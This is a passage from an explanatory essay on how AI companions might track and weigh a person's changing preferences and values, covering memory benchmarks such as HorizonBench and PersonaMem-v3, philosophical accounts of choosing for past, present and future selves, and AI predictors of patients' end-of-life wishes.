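Even a companion with a good store and a sensible way of updating needs testing. The test must involve a preference that has changed, and must distinguish answers based on the old preference from ordinary mistakes. Quizzing the companion on what Ines said at 30 wouldn't help, because one that never updates could get every question right. Real conversations are poor test material because people rarely announce that a preference has changed, let alone when or why.

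Li and colleagues avoided the problem by inventing the users. Besides their survey of 160 people, HorizonBench includes a test for AI models. The version of 19 November 2026 has 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users.

### How HorizonBench works

A program first decides what a simulated user prefers at each point in a six-month period, and language models then write conversations to fit. The researchers therefore know every preference, when it changed and which event changed it. The procedure is roughly this:

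1. The program gives each user a background and a set of linked preferences, so that a change in diet, for example, can affect the choice of restaurants.
2. From time to time it considers a life event, which has a 15 per cent chance of changing the user's preferences. If it does, a language model writes an event that could plausibly change two to five linked preferences, along with the new ones.
3. A short conversation mentions the event but not the new preferences. Later conversations may reveal them, because the models write those from the updated description of the user.
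4. At least 30 days after a preference last came up, the user makes a request to which it matters. The model under test reads the whole history, about 163,000 tokens on average, and picks the best of five replies.

One simulated user, Mei Ling Chen, runs a restaurant in Philadelphia. In September she tells her assistant about a breakup, says she wants someone to listen, and enjoys its story about artisans repairing a temple mural. That autumn her restaurant has a fire and then wins a heritage award. In December, the night before a radio debate about the future of her block, she asks for "a confidence jolt".

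One of the five replies tells a story, another gives a three-step plan, and the others offer questions to reflect on, quick tips and sympathy. The plan is the right answer because the program changed her preference in November. The story matches her *superseded preference*, one she once expressed but no longer has.

One of the four wrong replies reflects the old preference, so the researchers can see how often a model chooses it by mistake. If a model's mistakes had nothing to do with the old preference, they should spread evenly, with about 25 per cent falling on that reply. The researchers also compare accuracy on changed preferences, which make up 59 per cent of the questions, with accuracy on unchanged ones.

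### What the 25 models scored

Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, at 52.8 per cent. Ten of the 25 models scored below the 20 per cent expected from random guessing.

| Correct answers, per cent | All questions | Changed preferences | Unchanged preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 52.8 | 51.3 | 54.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.2 | 38.4 | 45.3 |
| GPT-4o | 24.6 | 23.9 | 25.7 |
| GPT-5 | 13.5 | 12.2 | 15.4 |
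| Average of 25 models | 26.3 | 25.1 | 27.9 |

All 25 models were less accurate on changed preferences, by 2.7 points on average. When they were wrong, they picked the old preference 29.2 per cent of the time, and every model did so more than 25 per cent of the time.

These differences are consistent but small. In 100 questions about changed preferences, the average model gets 75 wrong, and about 22 of those wrong answers are the old preference. If the wrong answers were spread evenly across the wrong options, about 19 would be, so a bias toward the old preference accounts for roughly three extra mistakes. Models also do nearly as badly when nothing has changed, so most of HorizonBench's difficulty has little to do with change.

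Some of the difficulty comes from how the questions were filtered. Li and colleagues gave 45,006 candidate questions to five models without the history and kept only the 9.4 per cent that all five got wrong. This was sensible, because a model that can guess the answer from the replies alone doesn't need to know the user. But the filter also favours questions whose right answer a language model is unlikely to pick, so a model can score below chance. GPT-5 may score so badly partly because it makes the same guesses as the two OpenAI models used in the filter.

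A looser filter, which kept questions that at least three of the five got wrong, left the gap between changed and unchanged preferences at about 2.5 points but raised average accuracy by 11.9 points. So the score of 52.8 per cent is a poor guide to how often a companion would be wrong in ordinary use.

The tendency to pick the old preference also depends on which model wrote the conversations. When OpenAI's o3 wrote them, the old preference made up 38.2 per cent of wrong answers, but with the other two models it made up 25.7 and 24.6 per cent, about what chance would give. The accuracy gap is more reliable, at between 2.5 and 2.9 points for all three.

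Long histories don't seem to explain the gap. When the researchers used shorter histories and tested preferences within two weeks of their last mention, accuracy on unchanged preferences rose slightly, but the gap widened to 5.7 points. Repeating the new preference didn't reliably help. In o3's conversations, models averaged 20.8 per cent when the new preference had come up more often than the old one, and 34.4 per cent when it had come up less often. A model that weighed the evidence by Bayes' rule should show the opposite pattern.

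### What one added sentence changes

The most informative part of HorizonBench is a smaller experiment on 200 questions with two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4. Li and colleagues cut each history down to the conversations that showed the old preference, the one that mentioned the life event, and any later ones that showed the new preference. The shortened histories had a median length of only 5,300 tokens. In another version, they added a sentence in which the user states the new preference.

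| Correct answers, per cent | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5 | 63.5 |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0 | 58.0 |
| Relevant conversations and a sentence stating the change | 49.0 | 69.0 |

Removing everything irrelevant didn't help, so the models' main problem wasn't finding the evidence. Adding the sentence raised accuracy by 22 points for GPT-6 Astra (95 per cent confidence interval 14.5 to 29.5) and by 11 points for Gemini 4 (3 to 19).

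This matched-evidence test deserves more weight than the averages over 25 models because it changes one thing at a time. The question, the five replies and the model stay the same, so an oddly worded reply or an unusually hard question affects both versions. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu et al., 2026) argues that this kind of comparison should be standard, and that nobody should blame a failure on a task's length without checking how the same system does on matched short tasks.

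Telling a model what has changed prevents only some of its errors. With the relevant conversations, GPT-6 Astra got 73 questions in 100 wrong, and adding a sentence that stated the change removed 22 of those errors. For Gemini 4, it removed 11 of 42. Failing to infer the change therefore explains between a quarter and a third of the errors here, and the models made the rest even after the user had said what they wanted.

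Some of those remaining errors may come from the benchmark itself. When the same two models had to name the preference expressed in a single reply, their answers matched the researchers' label only about 82 per cent of the time. But word-matching doesn't explain the gains, because a paraphrase that never named the new preference worked almost as well.

The gains were larger where the life event was the only sign of a change. On 109 such questions, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 20.2 to 46.8 per cent. On the other 91, where a later conversation also showed the new preference, it rose from 35.2 to 51.6 per cent. Ines is in the first situation, because her companion has a record of her father's illness but she has never told it what matters more to her now.

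### Whether there is a right answer to find

A wrong answer shows that a model missed a change only if the change can be inferred from the evidence. To check this, Li and colleagues took 60 of the questions and showed three people the user's old preference and what the user had said about the life event. The three people then chose which of five preferences the user would have afterwards. At least two of them chose the intended answer on 52 of the 60 questions, and all three chose it on 42.

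That is good evidence that most of the questions make sense. However, someone who sees an old preference next to a dramatic event may well expect a change. The people also had a much easier task than the models, because they didn't have to find the event in a long history or recognise the preference in a reply.

Real people also react to the same event in different ways. After a fire, one restaurant owner might want step-by-step plans, while another might want even more comfort than before. In HorizonBench, the program sets the reaction, and an assistant that guesses the typical one will usually be right. Guessing would be riskier with Ines, because her refusals fit several explanations.

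The main results are also out of date. The 25 models include no Claude model newer than Opus 4.5, so Claude Opus 5.5 is untested, and the newest OpenAI model is GPT-5. Li and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 only on small sets of questions. Gemini 4 scored 63.5 per cent, which suggests that some newer models would beat the best published score, but GPT-6 Astra scored 28.5 per cent, which suggests that others would not.

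### Whether retrieval or notes help

Companions usually answer from selected passages, so the researchers also replaced the full history with ten messages. They chose these by keyword search, by two kinds of similarity search, or by taking the latest ten. Every method lowered accuracy for all five models they tested, and Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy fell by 9 to 12 points.

Keyword search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5 per cent of questions, less than the 22.1 per cent expected from picking messages at random. Keyword search relies on shared words, and a message about a fire may have few in common with a request for encouragement before a debate.

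GPT-4.1 scored 19.9 per cent with Mem0's notes and 19.3 per cent with the full history. We can learn little about Mem0 from this, because GPT-4.1 was already close to guessing with the full history and might have failed even with perfect notes.

A more useful test had the newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4, answer from their own notes. Each read only the relevant conversations and wrote up to 400 words, with instructions to record any changed preference and the reason for it. GPT-6 Astra scored 21.5 per cent and Gemini 4 scored 42.0 per cent. Gemini 4's score was 16 points lower than when it read the conversations directly, even though it had written the notes itself and been told to record changes. A companion that answers from a profile could lose just as much accuracy.

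### From choosing a reply to acting on a change

HorizonBench has models choose from a list, which can overstate their ability. The models that Dey and colleagues tested were much better at picking a suitable reply than at writing one. Even their success at picking was less impressive than it looked, because two of the four replies were suitable.

In STALE, Chao and colleagues' test with the cyclist's broken leg, models write their answers. Experts checked the cases, and each history contains up to 150,000 tokens of mostly unrelated conversation. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest among the existing models tested, at 55.2 per cent. That score combines the results from three ways of asking, and the differences between those results matter more than the total.

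A user who lives in Seattle might later mention setting up utilities for a flat in Portland. In cases like this, where both statements concern the same thing, Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the change 92 per cent of the time when asked directly. But it took the change into account in 71 per cent of ordinary requests, and objected to false assumptions only 30 per cent of the time. A designer who tested only with direct questions would therefore think the problem was nearly solved.

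Most of STALE concerns facts and routines. For example, a user who breaks a leg has to stop cycling to work but may love cycling as much as before. A companion could do well on such cases and still not be able to tell whether Ines no longer wants the career or just has no one to look after her father.

*VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an assistant can act on a user's preferences when ordering food, choosing shops and booking travel. It has 56 hand-built users with more than 2,000 preferences, some of which appear, lapse or change as the tasks go on. The assistant must infer these preferences from past conversations and logs of orders and searches, which also contain misleading clues. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, completing 50.3 per cent of tasks on average and succeeding in all four attempts at 33.7 per cent of them.

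Even when *VitaBench 2.0* gave the Claude models each user's true preferences, they averaged only 51.2 per cent, partly because one mistake can fail a whole task. A newer method, *AutoPersona* (2026), met 78.4 per cent of the individual requirements but reached the right outcome in only 48.4 per cent of tasks. *VitaBench 2.0*'s main score also combines changed and unchanged preferences, so it doesn't show how many failures came from relying on an outdated preference.

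### Being right before and after

A test that covers only the period after a change can pass an assistant that never noticed the change. Suppose an assistant always asks before sending an email. If a user who once found this annoying comes to want it, the assistant will seem to have adapted.

*Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts a success only if the assistant was right both before and after the change. Its benchmark, MemPABench, covers 14 preferences about how an assistant should behave, such as how much it explains and when it acts without asking. Each preference can differ between work and personal life. The four simulated users have the habits of characters from *The Big Bang Theory* and *The Office*, but different names, so that models can't rely on what they know about the shows.

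Each user goes through 99 sessions over four months and reacts to what the assistant does. Five of each user's preferences change during that time, each after something the assistant did had an unwelcome consequence.

| Memory | Right before and after the change, per cent |
|---|---|
| None | 11.2 |
| Three retrieval systems | 10.8 to 15.0 |
| A text file that the assistant reads in full | 25.4 |
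| None, but told the current preference | 98.3 |

The text file more than doubled the score, but there were only 20 changes to notice, so the gain was about five changes. Assistants with the file did worse when a user wanted different things at work and at home. They got both right 14.4 per cent of the time, compared with 21.8 per cent for assistants with no memory, and tended to carry a preference from one setting into the other.

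The 98.3 per cent result shows that models can select a preference when someone states it, but following it is harder. One assistant correctly selected the preference for hiding its reasoning, but then added a section headed "Why that day:" with three reasons.

### Data from real behaviour

*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to using real people. It starts from more than a million social media actions over 30 days, such as likes, saves and skipped posts. To protect privacy, the underlying dataset pools about ten people with similar interests and draws each artificial user from the pool. GPT-5.5 then wrote the 200 users' personalities, posts and chats.

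The interests in PersonaMem-v3 rise and fall partly as real ones do, but each user combines several people's behaviour, so no actual person could confirm that the researchers have understood that user. An apparent change in a user's interests might even come from this mixing.

The best system, Claude Opus 4.8 with tools for searching the files, scored 53.7 per cent overall. On questions about changed or expired preferences, scores ranged from 56.9 to 79.7. GPT-5.5 did best on these questions when it answered from a running text summary, and scored 73.1 with the full history. Notes had the opposite effect in HorizonBench, so a designer shouldn't assume from either result that summaries generally help or hurt.

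PersonaMem-v3 also penalises an assistant for including personal details that don't belong in an answer, such as mentioning a user's interest in cosmetic surgery when recommending a hotel. None of the other four has such a broad set of tests for this. A companion that knows someone's whole life will have many chances to make this mistake.

| Test | Users | What changes | Best published score | What it adds |
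|---|---|---|---|---|
| HorizonBench | 360, invented | Preferences, including how the assistant should reply | 52.8% | The old preference is one of the answers |
| STALE | 400 invented cases | Mostly facts and routines | 55.2% among existing models | Three ways of asking about one change |
| MemPABench | 4, modelled on TV characters | How the assistant should behave | 25.4% on changes, averaged over four models | The assistant must be right before and after |
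| VitaBench 2.0 | 56, invented | Everyday tastes and needs | 50.3% in the original study | The assistant has to carry out tasks |
| PersonaMem-v3 | 200, drawn from pooled real activity | Interests and short-term aims | 53.7% overall | Needless personalisation counts against it |

The percentages measure different things, so they don't show which test is hardest. None of the five tests follows a real person over time, and the longest covers six months. None was designed to test a change in values like the one Ines may have gone through.

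### A better test

Tests with real users have been even shorter. *MultiSessionCollab* (2026) had 19 people work with an assistant for three sessions each. *Enabling Personalized Long-term Interactions in LLM-based Agents through Persistent Memory* (2025) describes a five-day pilot with seven people, three of whom left after the first day.

A proper test would follow people for years and use their own later judgement as the standard. One way to run it would be:

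1. Every six months, participants write down what matters most to them and why, and answer a values questionnaire. They repeat the questionnaire two weeks later to measure their retest consistency.
2. On the same dates, the companion writes its own account of what they care about, what has changed and how sure it is. The researchers keep this sealed so that participants don't read it first.
3. When a participant faces a decision like Ines's, the companion also records which considerations it expects to matter most.
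4. A year or two later, the participant reads several accounts without knowing where they came from. One is the companion's, one comes from its oldest profile, and one describes a similar person. The participant says which fits best and corrects it.

Later judgements can be wrong because people can misremember what they used to care about. Researchers can check these judgements against the notes from step 1. If Ines says at 43 that she never really wanted the promotion, but wrote at 41 that she badly did, the researchers should report both accounts, not just the one that makes the companion look more accurate.

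The test also has to include plenty of values and preferences that haven't changed. In one part of the benchmark in *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026), the simulated users never change, so any update is an error. Another part tests whether sarcasm, typos and weak evidence cause the assistant to update when it shouldn't. The paper also reports on 40 real people who used an assistant for two to three weeks and labeled the preferences it had extracted.

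Their results show how much needless updating can matter. A memory that favours recent statements followed 85.7 per cent of genuine changes but also accepted 41.2 per cent of the misleading ones. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that these rates applied to 100 preferences of which ten had changed:

| Method | Changes caught, of 10 | Needless updates, of 90 | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0 | 0 | 10 |
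| Favour recent statements | 9 | 37 | 39 |
| Use the full history | 7 | 28 | 31 |
| CAPTURE, the researchers' own system | 8 | 8 | 10 |

A test should report more than the total number of errors, because an assistant that never updates makes about as many errors as one that uses CAPTURE, but only the one using CAPTURE detects when someone has changed. The test should also give more weight to errors that would affect a big decision, since a wrong note about Ines's career matters more than one about window seats.

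Such a study would need hundreds of participants. Estimating the share of changes a companion notices, with a margin of error of ten percentage points either way, requires about 100 changes. If one participant in 20 had a lasting change in an important value each year, there would be about 100 changes among 400 people over five years. If a fifth of the remaining participants dropped out each year, the study would need to start with about 600.

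Researchers could get a first answer sooner from people who already have years of conversations with an assistant. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) used participants' own ChatGPT memory profiles, though its repeat test doesn't capture long-term change. With people's consent, researchers could give a companion each person's conversations up to last year, have it write a sealed description of what the person cares about, and then ask the person. They could also add a sentence from the person saying what has changed, as Li and colleagues did, and see whether the companion's advice improves. Better advice would mean the companion had missed the change. Otherwise, either it had already noticed or it can't use what it knows, and the sealed description would help show which.

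## How to choose between past, present and future values

Suppose a companion knows exactly how Ines values the job abroad at three ages, on a scale where staying at home always scores 0. The job scores +8 by the values she held at 30. Now she is 41 and her father is ill, and it scores −2. If she takes it, she will look back at 50 and give it −6. The companion still has to decide what to advise, because her past values favor the job but her present and future values don't.

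### Present values only

The simplest rule is to go by what Ines values at 41. She is the one making the decision, and autonomy, a person's authority to run their own life, normally includes the freedom to change their mind. The philosopher Derek Parfit recalled that when he was young he most wanted to be a poet, and wanted this even if he later lost the desire. He did lose it, and it is hard to believe he then had much reason to write poems. The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it would be strange to decide partly by what one wanted ten years ago.

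Pettigrew argues in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018) that Brandt's view is too strong. In one example, Blandine spends years preparing to be a musician. She gives up time with friends to practise, and studies hard at school so that she can support herself. Then her values change, and she wants to study physics at a university that has offered her a place because of that work. Pettigrew compares her with Roshni, whose late grandmother worked long hours for the family and taught her poetry and mathematics. If Roshni were nearly undecided about going to university and went because her grandmother had wanted it, her choice would seem reasonable. Blandine may likewise give some weight to the values of the past selves whose sacrifices she benefits from.

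Ines is in a similar position, since the firm is presumably offering her the promotion because of the weekends she worked in her thirties. The comparison with Roshni suggests that Ines could accept it to give something back to her younger self. That motive can look like the sunk cost fallacy, but in the fallacy people persist with something only because of what they have already put into it. The comparison works only if a past self is rather like another person, and many people don't think of their younger selves that way.

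Following only a person's present values can also be unfair to their future self. Parfit described a boy who starts smoking, knowing that it may make him suffer greatly in fifty years and hardly caring. A companion that followed the boy's present values would help him buy cigarettes. Most adults do care about their own future, though, so their present values protect it to some extent.

Even someone who accepts the rule has to work out which present wishes express present values. Pettigrew discusses Bill, a lifelong atheist who has always valued facing death without religion. On his deathbed he is terrified and wants a priest. Pettigrew thinks Bill's values haven't changed and that fear is interfering with their normal influence on him. Brenda converts after days in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà*, is fatally injured in a car accident on the way home, and asks for a priest. Her request expresses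 what she now values. A companion that knew only that Bill and Brenda had each asked for a priest couldn't tell which request reflected a change in values.

### Standing instructions

Some past wishes have a stronger claim because the person intended them to last. A *standing instruction* is a request that someone wants the companion to keep following even when it conflicts with their later wishes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems. She asks her assistant to help her be healthier and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that instruction and help her order fast food.

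The best argument for refusing is that Alice expected to make this request. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely, and told them to ignore any later order to untie him. Some psychiatric patients make *Ulysses contracts*, in which they ask for treatment during a future relapse, even if they refuse it at the time. If Alice's assistant gives in whenever she asks, her earlier instruction achieves nothing, and she loses a means of self-control she chose.

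However, the Alice who wants fast food is also a competent adult, and she may have learned something new. Her doctor may have told her that she has recovered, or the diet may be making her miserable. Ulysses's crew expected the Sirens to disable his judgement for a short time, but an assistant has no comparable reason to distrust Alice's judgement for the rest of her life. Someone who has received a promise can also normally release the other person from it.

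Parfit questioned that last point with the case of a young Russian socialist who will inherit vast estates. He signs a document giving the land to the peasants. Only his wife can cancel it, and he makes her promise not to, even if he later asks. Years later, he has lost his ideals and asks her to cancel it. Parfit thinks she should keep her promise, because in an ethically important sense the young man was a different person, and the older one can't release her on his behalf.

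If companions worked this way, young users would have great power over their older selves. The example is also persuasive partly because the peasants would lose the land. If a young landowner had made his wife promise never to let him give his land away, and he later wanted to, far fewer people would want her to hold him to it. Alice's dinner mainly affects Alice, so her earlier self has a weaker claim than the socialist's earlier self.

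The choice depends on whether Alice is tempted or has changed her values. If she asks for a burger late at night and regrets it every morning, she is probably more like Bill. If she has said calmly for several weeks that she is done with the diet, she is more like Brenda. A companion could make the choice easier by asking her, when she gives the instruction, what it is for, how long it should last and how she would cancel it. She might decide that a cancellation takes effect only the next morning, which would protect her from a craving without binding her for decades.

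When Ines told the companion "My career comes first," she was saying what mattered to her. She didn't ask the companion to hold her to it, so the companion would be inventing a commitment if it treated her sentence as binding.

### Values Ines does not have yet

Ines at 50 will have to live with the result, which is a good reason to consider what she will value then, but that is hard to find out. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people can learn what some experiences are like only by having them, and that these experiences may also change what people care about. Paul's best-known example is having a first child. Someone who has never been a parent can't work out how good parenthood would be for them, because they don't know what it is like or what values they would judge it by once they were a parent. Living abroad while a parent is dying could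 be similar.

One reply is to treat future values as uncertain and estimate them from people who have already made the choice. A company with millions of users would have plenty of evidence. Pettigrew defends a version of this reply, but accepts that sparse statistics alone don't justify an estimate. Paul objects that people who choose this way defer to other people's values, and so become alienated from their own decisions. A companion could reduce the problem by telling Ines what other people reported after moving and letting her judge whether she resembles them. She couldn't judge this if the companion built those reports into its recommendation without telling her.

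Even a correct prediction that Ines will be glad she went would be a poor reason to go, because people often become attached to the life they have and she might be equally glad to have stayed. Pettigrew argues that the useful comparison is between how highly she would rate life abroad if she went and how highly she would rate life at home if she stayed. The long-term test proposed above has the same problem because it uses participants' later judgements. At 43, Ines can help check a description of what she cared about at 41, but her happiness with her choice wouldn't show that the companion had advised her well.

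In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard treats a change of values as something people can work towards. A student might take a music class to learn to love classical music, knowing that her present reasons for listening fall short of the ones she hopes to have. Callard calls such present reasons *proleptic*, meaning that they anticipate a value the student will fully grasp only later. Callard emphasises a gradual process to which the person contributes, rather than the leap into the unknown that Paul emphasises.

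Ines may be in the middle of such a process. Her refusals could be early attempts to become a daughter who is there when her father needs her, even though her career still matters to her. Advice based only on what she values today would then miss what she is trying to do. But almost any change of behaviour can look like an aspiration, and a companion could use the idea to push her towards becoming the person it thinks she should be.

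It would be better justified if she had expressed the wish herself, as Pettigrew's Giang does. Giang values seriousness in everything but would like to value it slightly less, and is considering spending more time with a friend who has a better balance. Even then, Pettigrew doesn't think that what people want to want should simply overrule what they want now.

### Averaging the three selves

Pettigrew's own solution is to treat a person as a group made up of past, present and future selves. The present self makes the decision on behalf of the group, much as a chief executive does for a company. Each self scores each option, and the present self takes a weighted average:

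score of an option = (past weight × past score) + (present weight × present score) + (future weight × future score)

The weights add up to 1. In the full theory, the person repeats this calculation for every way things might turn out and multiplies each result by its probability. The probabilities come from the present self alone, because present beliefs should already take account of what earlier selves knew.

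For the job abroad, the answer depends on the weights:

| Weights at 30, 41 and 50 | Calculation | Score of the job |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 1.6 − 1.0 − 1.8 | −1.2 |
| One third each | (8 − 2 − 6) ÷ 3 | 0 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 3.2 − 0.8 − 1.2 | +1.2 |

Staying at home scores 0, so it scores higher than going under the first set of weights and lower under the last. Equal weights, which might seem fair, give a tie.

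Ines can still draw some conclusions without settling on exact weights. With these scores, the job comes out ahead only if the weight at 30 is more than 0.2 plus 0.4 times the weight at 50. So if she thinks her younger self should get at most a fifth of the total weight, the job can't come out ahead, however she divides the rest. Knowing this would be more useful to her than a single score based on weights the companion had picked.

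The score of +8 also has to reflect how good the job she is being offered now, with a sick father at home, would be by her old values. At 30, Ines may never have considered that situation. If she also cared about her parents then, this job might score much lower by those same values. The companion would have to infer that score, because she never stated it.

The decision may also affect which future self scores the options. Pettigrew's Aneri is choosing between working as a conservation officer, which she rates at 6, and joining the police, which she rates at 2. Police work would change her values so that she rated it at 18. With these ratings, she should join the police only if her future self gets more than a quarter of the weight. Likewise, if living abroad changed Ines so that at age 50 she rated it +5 instead of −6, the first row of the table would total +2.1 instead of −1.2. A companion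 that can influence her values could therefore also change the answer, a danger discussed in the next section.

### Whether the scores are on the same scale

The average makes sense only if a point means the same at every age. Suppose Ines felt everything intensely at 30, or just talked that way, so that her +8 at that age was worth only +4 on the scale she uses now. The last row of the table would then be −0.4, and the advice would change even with the same weights.

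Economists can measure how strongly a person values something at one time by asking what risks they would take for it. Suppose Ines thinks a certain job is as good as a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of the best outcome she can imagine and a 40 per cent chance of the worst. The job then sits 60 per cent of the way up her scale from worst to best. But this method doesn't show how her scale at 41 compares with her scale at 30.

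Pettigrew rejects the idea of setting the value of everyone's worst outcome at 0 and their best at 1. If someone imagined a more horrible outcome, the value of their old worst outcome would rise above 0, and the values of everything between it and the best would rise too. Lemon ice cream, for example, would become more valuable to them just because they had thought of a new form of torture.

In the book's preferred method, people compare differences in how much they value things. Ines might judge that the value she places on the promotion has fallen since she was 30 by as much as the gap she used to see between getting it and losing her job. Two suitable comparisons like this are enough to put her past and present values on one scale. A companion could ask her for them and show her what she wrote at the time, in case she misremembers how much she cared. Comparing her present values with those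 she will have at 50 is harder, and Paul doubts that people can do this for experiences that would transform them.

### Who sets the weights

Pettigrew finds almost no rule of rationality that fixes the weights, but suggests three things to consider: whether the present self benefits from another self's sacrifices, how many memories and beliefs the two selves share, and how similar their values are. For Ines, the sacrifices favour her self at 30, but similarity of values favours her self at 50, since her current −2 is nearer to −6 than to +8.

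In *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, Burri (2022) objects that this gives people little practical help. In one of Pettigrew's cases, Fernando can commit himself now to giving a tenth of his pension payments to charity. He wants to, but knows that when he retires he would rather spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks Fernando should commit himself, because his future self has such different values and so deserves less weight.

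Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will want to give to charity later. By the same reasoning, she should commit herself to the portraits. It seems at least as reasonable for her to give more weight to her future self, whose values are morally better. The theory allows this because people can add further considerations, but that means it can fit almost any decision.

Pettigrew largely accepts that the theory leaves a lot open. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), a summary for general readers from Open for Debate, says that people owe something to their future selves, and perhaps to past selves who made sacrifices, but that this leaves "a lot of wiggle room". This is a good reason for a companion not to set the weights itself. If it gave Ines's past values a weight of 0.4 instead of 0.2, its recommendation could change from staying to going, and she would have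 no way of knowing.

### When the person can no longer say

So far, Ines has been able to overrule the companion. Suppose instead that at 60 she tells it that if she ever has severe dementia, she doesn't want treatment for pneumonia. At 80 she has severe dementia and no longer remembers saying this. She seems content, and enjoys music and the garden. Then she gets pneumonia. Her instruction at 60 is an *advance directive*, a statement a person makes while competent about the care they want if they lose the ability to decide.

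In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the philosopher Ronald Dworkin defends following such a directive. He separates *experiential interests*, such as enjoying music, from *critical interests*, which concern whether a person's life goes well by their own standards. On this view, someone with severe dementia still has enjoyable experiences but can no longer judge what makes their life good. Ines last had that ability at 60, so the decision she made then keeps its authority even though she is happy at 80.

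Rebecca Dresser, a scholar of law and medical ethics, replied in 1995 that doctors should attend to the patient in front of them. People who write directives often don't know what dementia would be like for them, which is close to Paul's point about transformative experience. Many of them also care less than Dworkin assumes about making their whole life coherent. Letting a contented woman die for the sake of that coherence could mean sacrificing her to a plan that no longer means anything to her.

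In 1999, the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska argued that both sides had overlooked that many people with Alzheimer's disease can still value things. Valuing something doesn't require remembering one's whole life. If a patient thinks it would be a mistake to stop caring about her family, or feels ashamed of letting someone down, she still has values as well as desires. Other people should then help her act on them, even if she can't work out how herself. Ines at 80 would be expressing a value if she wanted to live because her grandson visits and she thinks he needs her, but merely enjoying the garden wouldn't show that she still has values.

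A lifelong record could help with this disagreement because it would cover the years between the directive and the illness. At 70, for example, Ines might have watched a friend live happily with dementia and said that her own directive was too harsh. Even on Dworkin's view, that remark would count, because she was still competent when she made it. If the companion had stored only the directive, it could not give the remark to her family and doctors.

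Changes of mind like this are not rare. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a systematic review in which most patients had stable preferences about end-of-life care, but roughly 30 per cent changed theirs unpredictably.

### Predicting what a patient would want

Many people never write a directive, so relatives usually have to decide for them as *surrogates*. They are normally meant to choose as the patient would have chosen. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposed an AI system to help them. An earlier proposal would have predicted a patient's wishes from the survey answers of similar people. The personalised version, the P4, would be a language model further trained on one patient's own emails, posts, health records and questionnaire answers. It would also estimate how certain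 the patient would be and how much they would want their family involved.

Earp and colleagues wrote that if someone had asked the system not to use posts from more than a decade ago because they no longer reflected their values, it should honour the request. But without such a request, the training would mix what Ines wrote at 30 with what she wrote at 60.

The case for a P4 depends partly on how badly relatives predict a person's wishes, and accounts of this differ. The 2024 proposal describes relatives as only slightly better than chance. Funer and Hempeler's *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) cites a systematic review in which relatives were wrong in around a third of hypothetical cases. Being right two-thirds of the time is clearly better than chance on a yes-or-no question, but it may not be better than always guessing the most common answer.

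Relatives may also have different priorities. In *End-of-life care values and treatment preferences among Japanese breast cancer patients*, 88 per cent of patients and 65 per cent of family members chose independence in daily life as a priority, while 37 per cent of patients and 52 per cent of family members chose living longer. A relative who assumed the patient shared their priorities would tend to choose too much life-prolonging treatment and give too little weight to independence.

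The closest thing to a test of a P4 so far is *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), which used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. The researchers built three models to predict whether someone would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One used demographic details, one used information that health records are likely to contain, and one added richer information about the person's preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the best was 70.6 per cent accurate.

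That is encouraging, but it isn't much above the two-thirds that relatives achieved in the earlier review, and the two figures come from different people and questions. The models also learned from survey answers, not from anyone's emails or conversations, so the result is only weak evidence on whether a companion's record would help. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) say in their reply to critics, *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, that they have not yet finished and formally tested their own prototype.

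The 2026 reply also cites the figure of about 85 per cent from Park and colleagues' interview study as evidence that language models can infer people's preferences. But that figure is the normalised score discussed earlier, and the study's questions weren't about treatment, so it is weak evidence that a P4 would correctly predict whether a patient would want resuscitation.

Testing a P4 properly would be difficult. An incapacitated patient can't confirm a prediction, and one who recovers may have changed because of the illness. Earp and colleagues suggest asking competent people about hypothetical situations and, where possible, studying patients shortly before they lose capacity. Asking about hypothetical situations, like any test on a single date, wouldn't show whether the system detects a change of mind.

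In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) thinks the whole approach is mistaken. If the patient's writings contain good evidence of their wishes, the family and doctors should read that evidence directly. If they don't, the P4 will still produce an answer that may sound just like the patient but is based on what people in general tend to say. Training also discards the date of each remark, who it was meant for and whether it was a joke. Marchegiani instead proposes a system that finds relevant statements and shows them word for word, with their date and context.

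For changing values, this is a serious objection. If Ines said one thing at 60 and another at 70, her family needs to see both statements in order, and a P4 might blend them into one confident answer. But the dilemma is a little too simple, because the best evidence may be spread over hundreds of small remarks, none of which is worth showing alone. The proposed system would also search by similarity, and in Shi's experiments, described earlier, such searches often missed the remarks that reveal a person's values. Earp and colleagues suggest something closer to a compromise, in which a P4 explains its answer by citing evidence such as a 1990 email in which the patient said he would never want to be kept alive in a certain state. The family could then read the email and decide whether it still counted.

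An accurate prediction may still lack the authority of a decision. Funer and Hempeler follow an older argument that an advance directive is an act, like signing a contract, and not just evidence of what someone would choose. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) warns that people may mistake an algorithm's confidence for ethical authority. It adds that medical records often leave out the preferences of marginalised patients, so predictions may be least accurate for the people doctors already tend to misunderstand.

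### Where the positions agree

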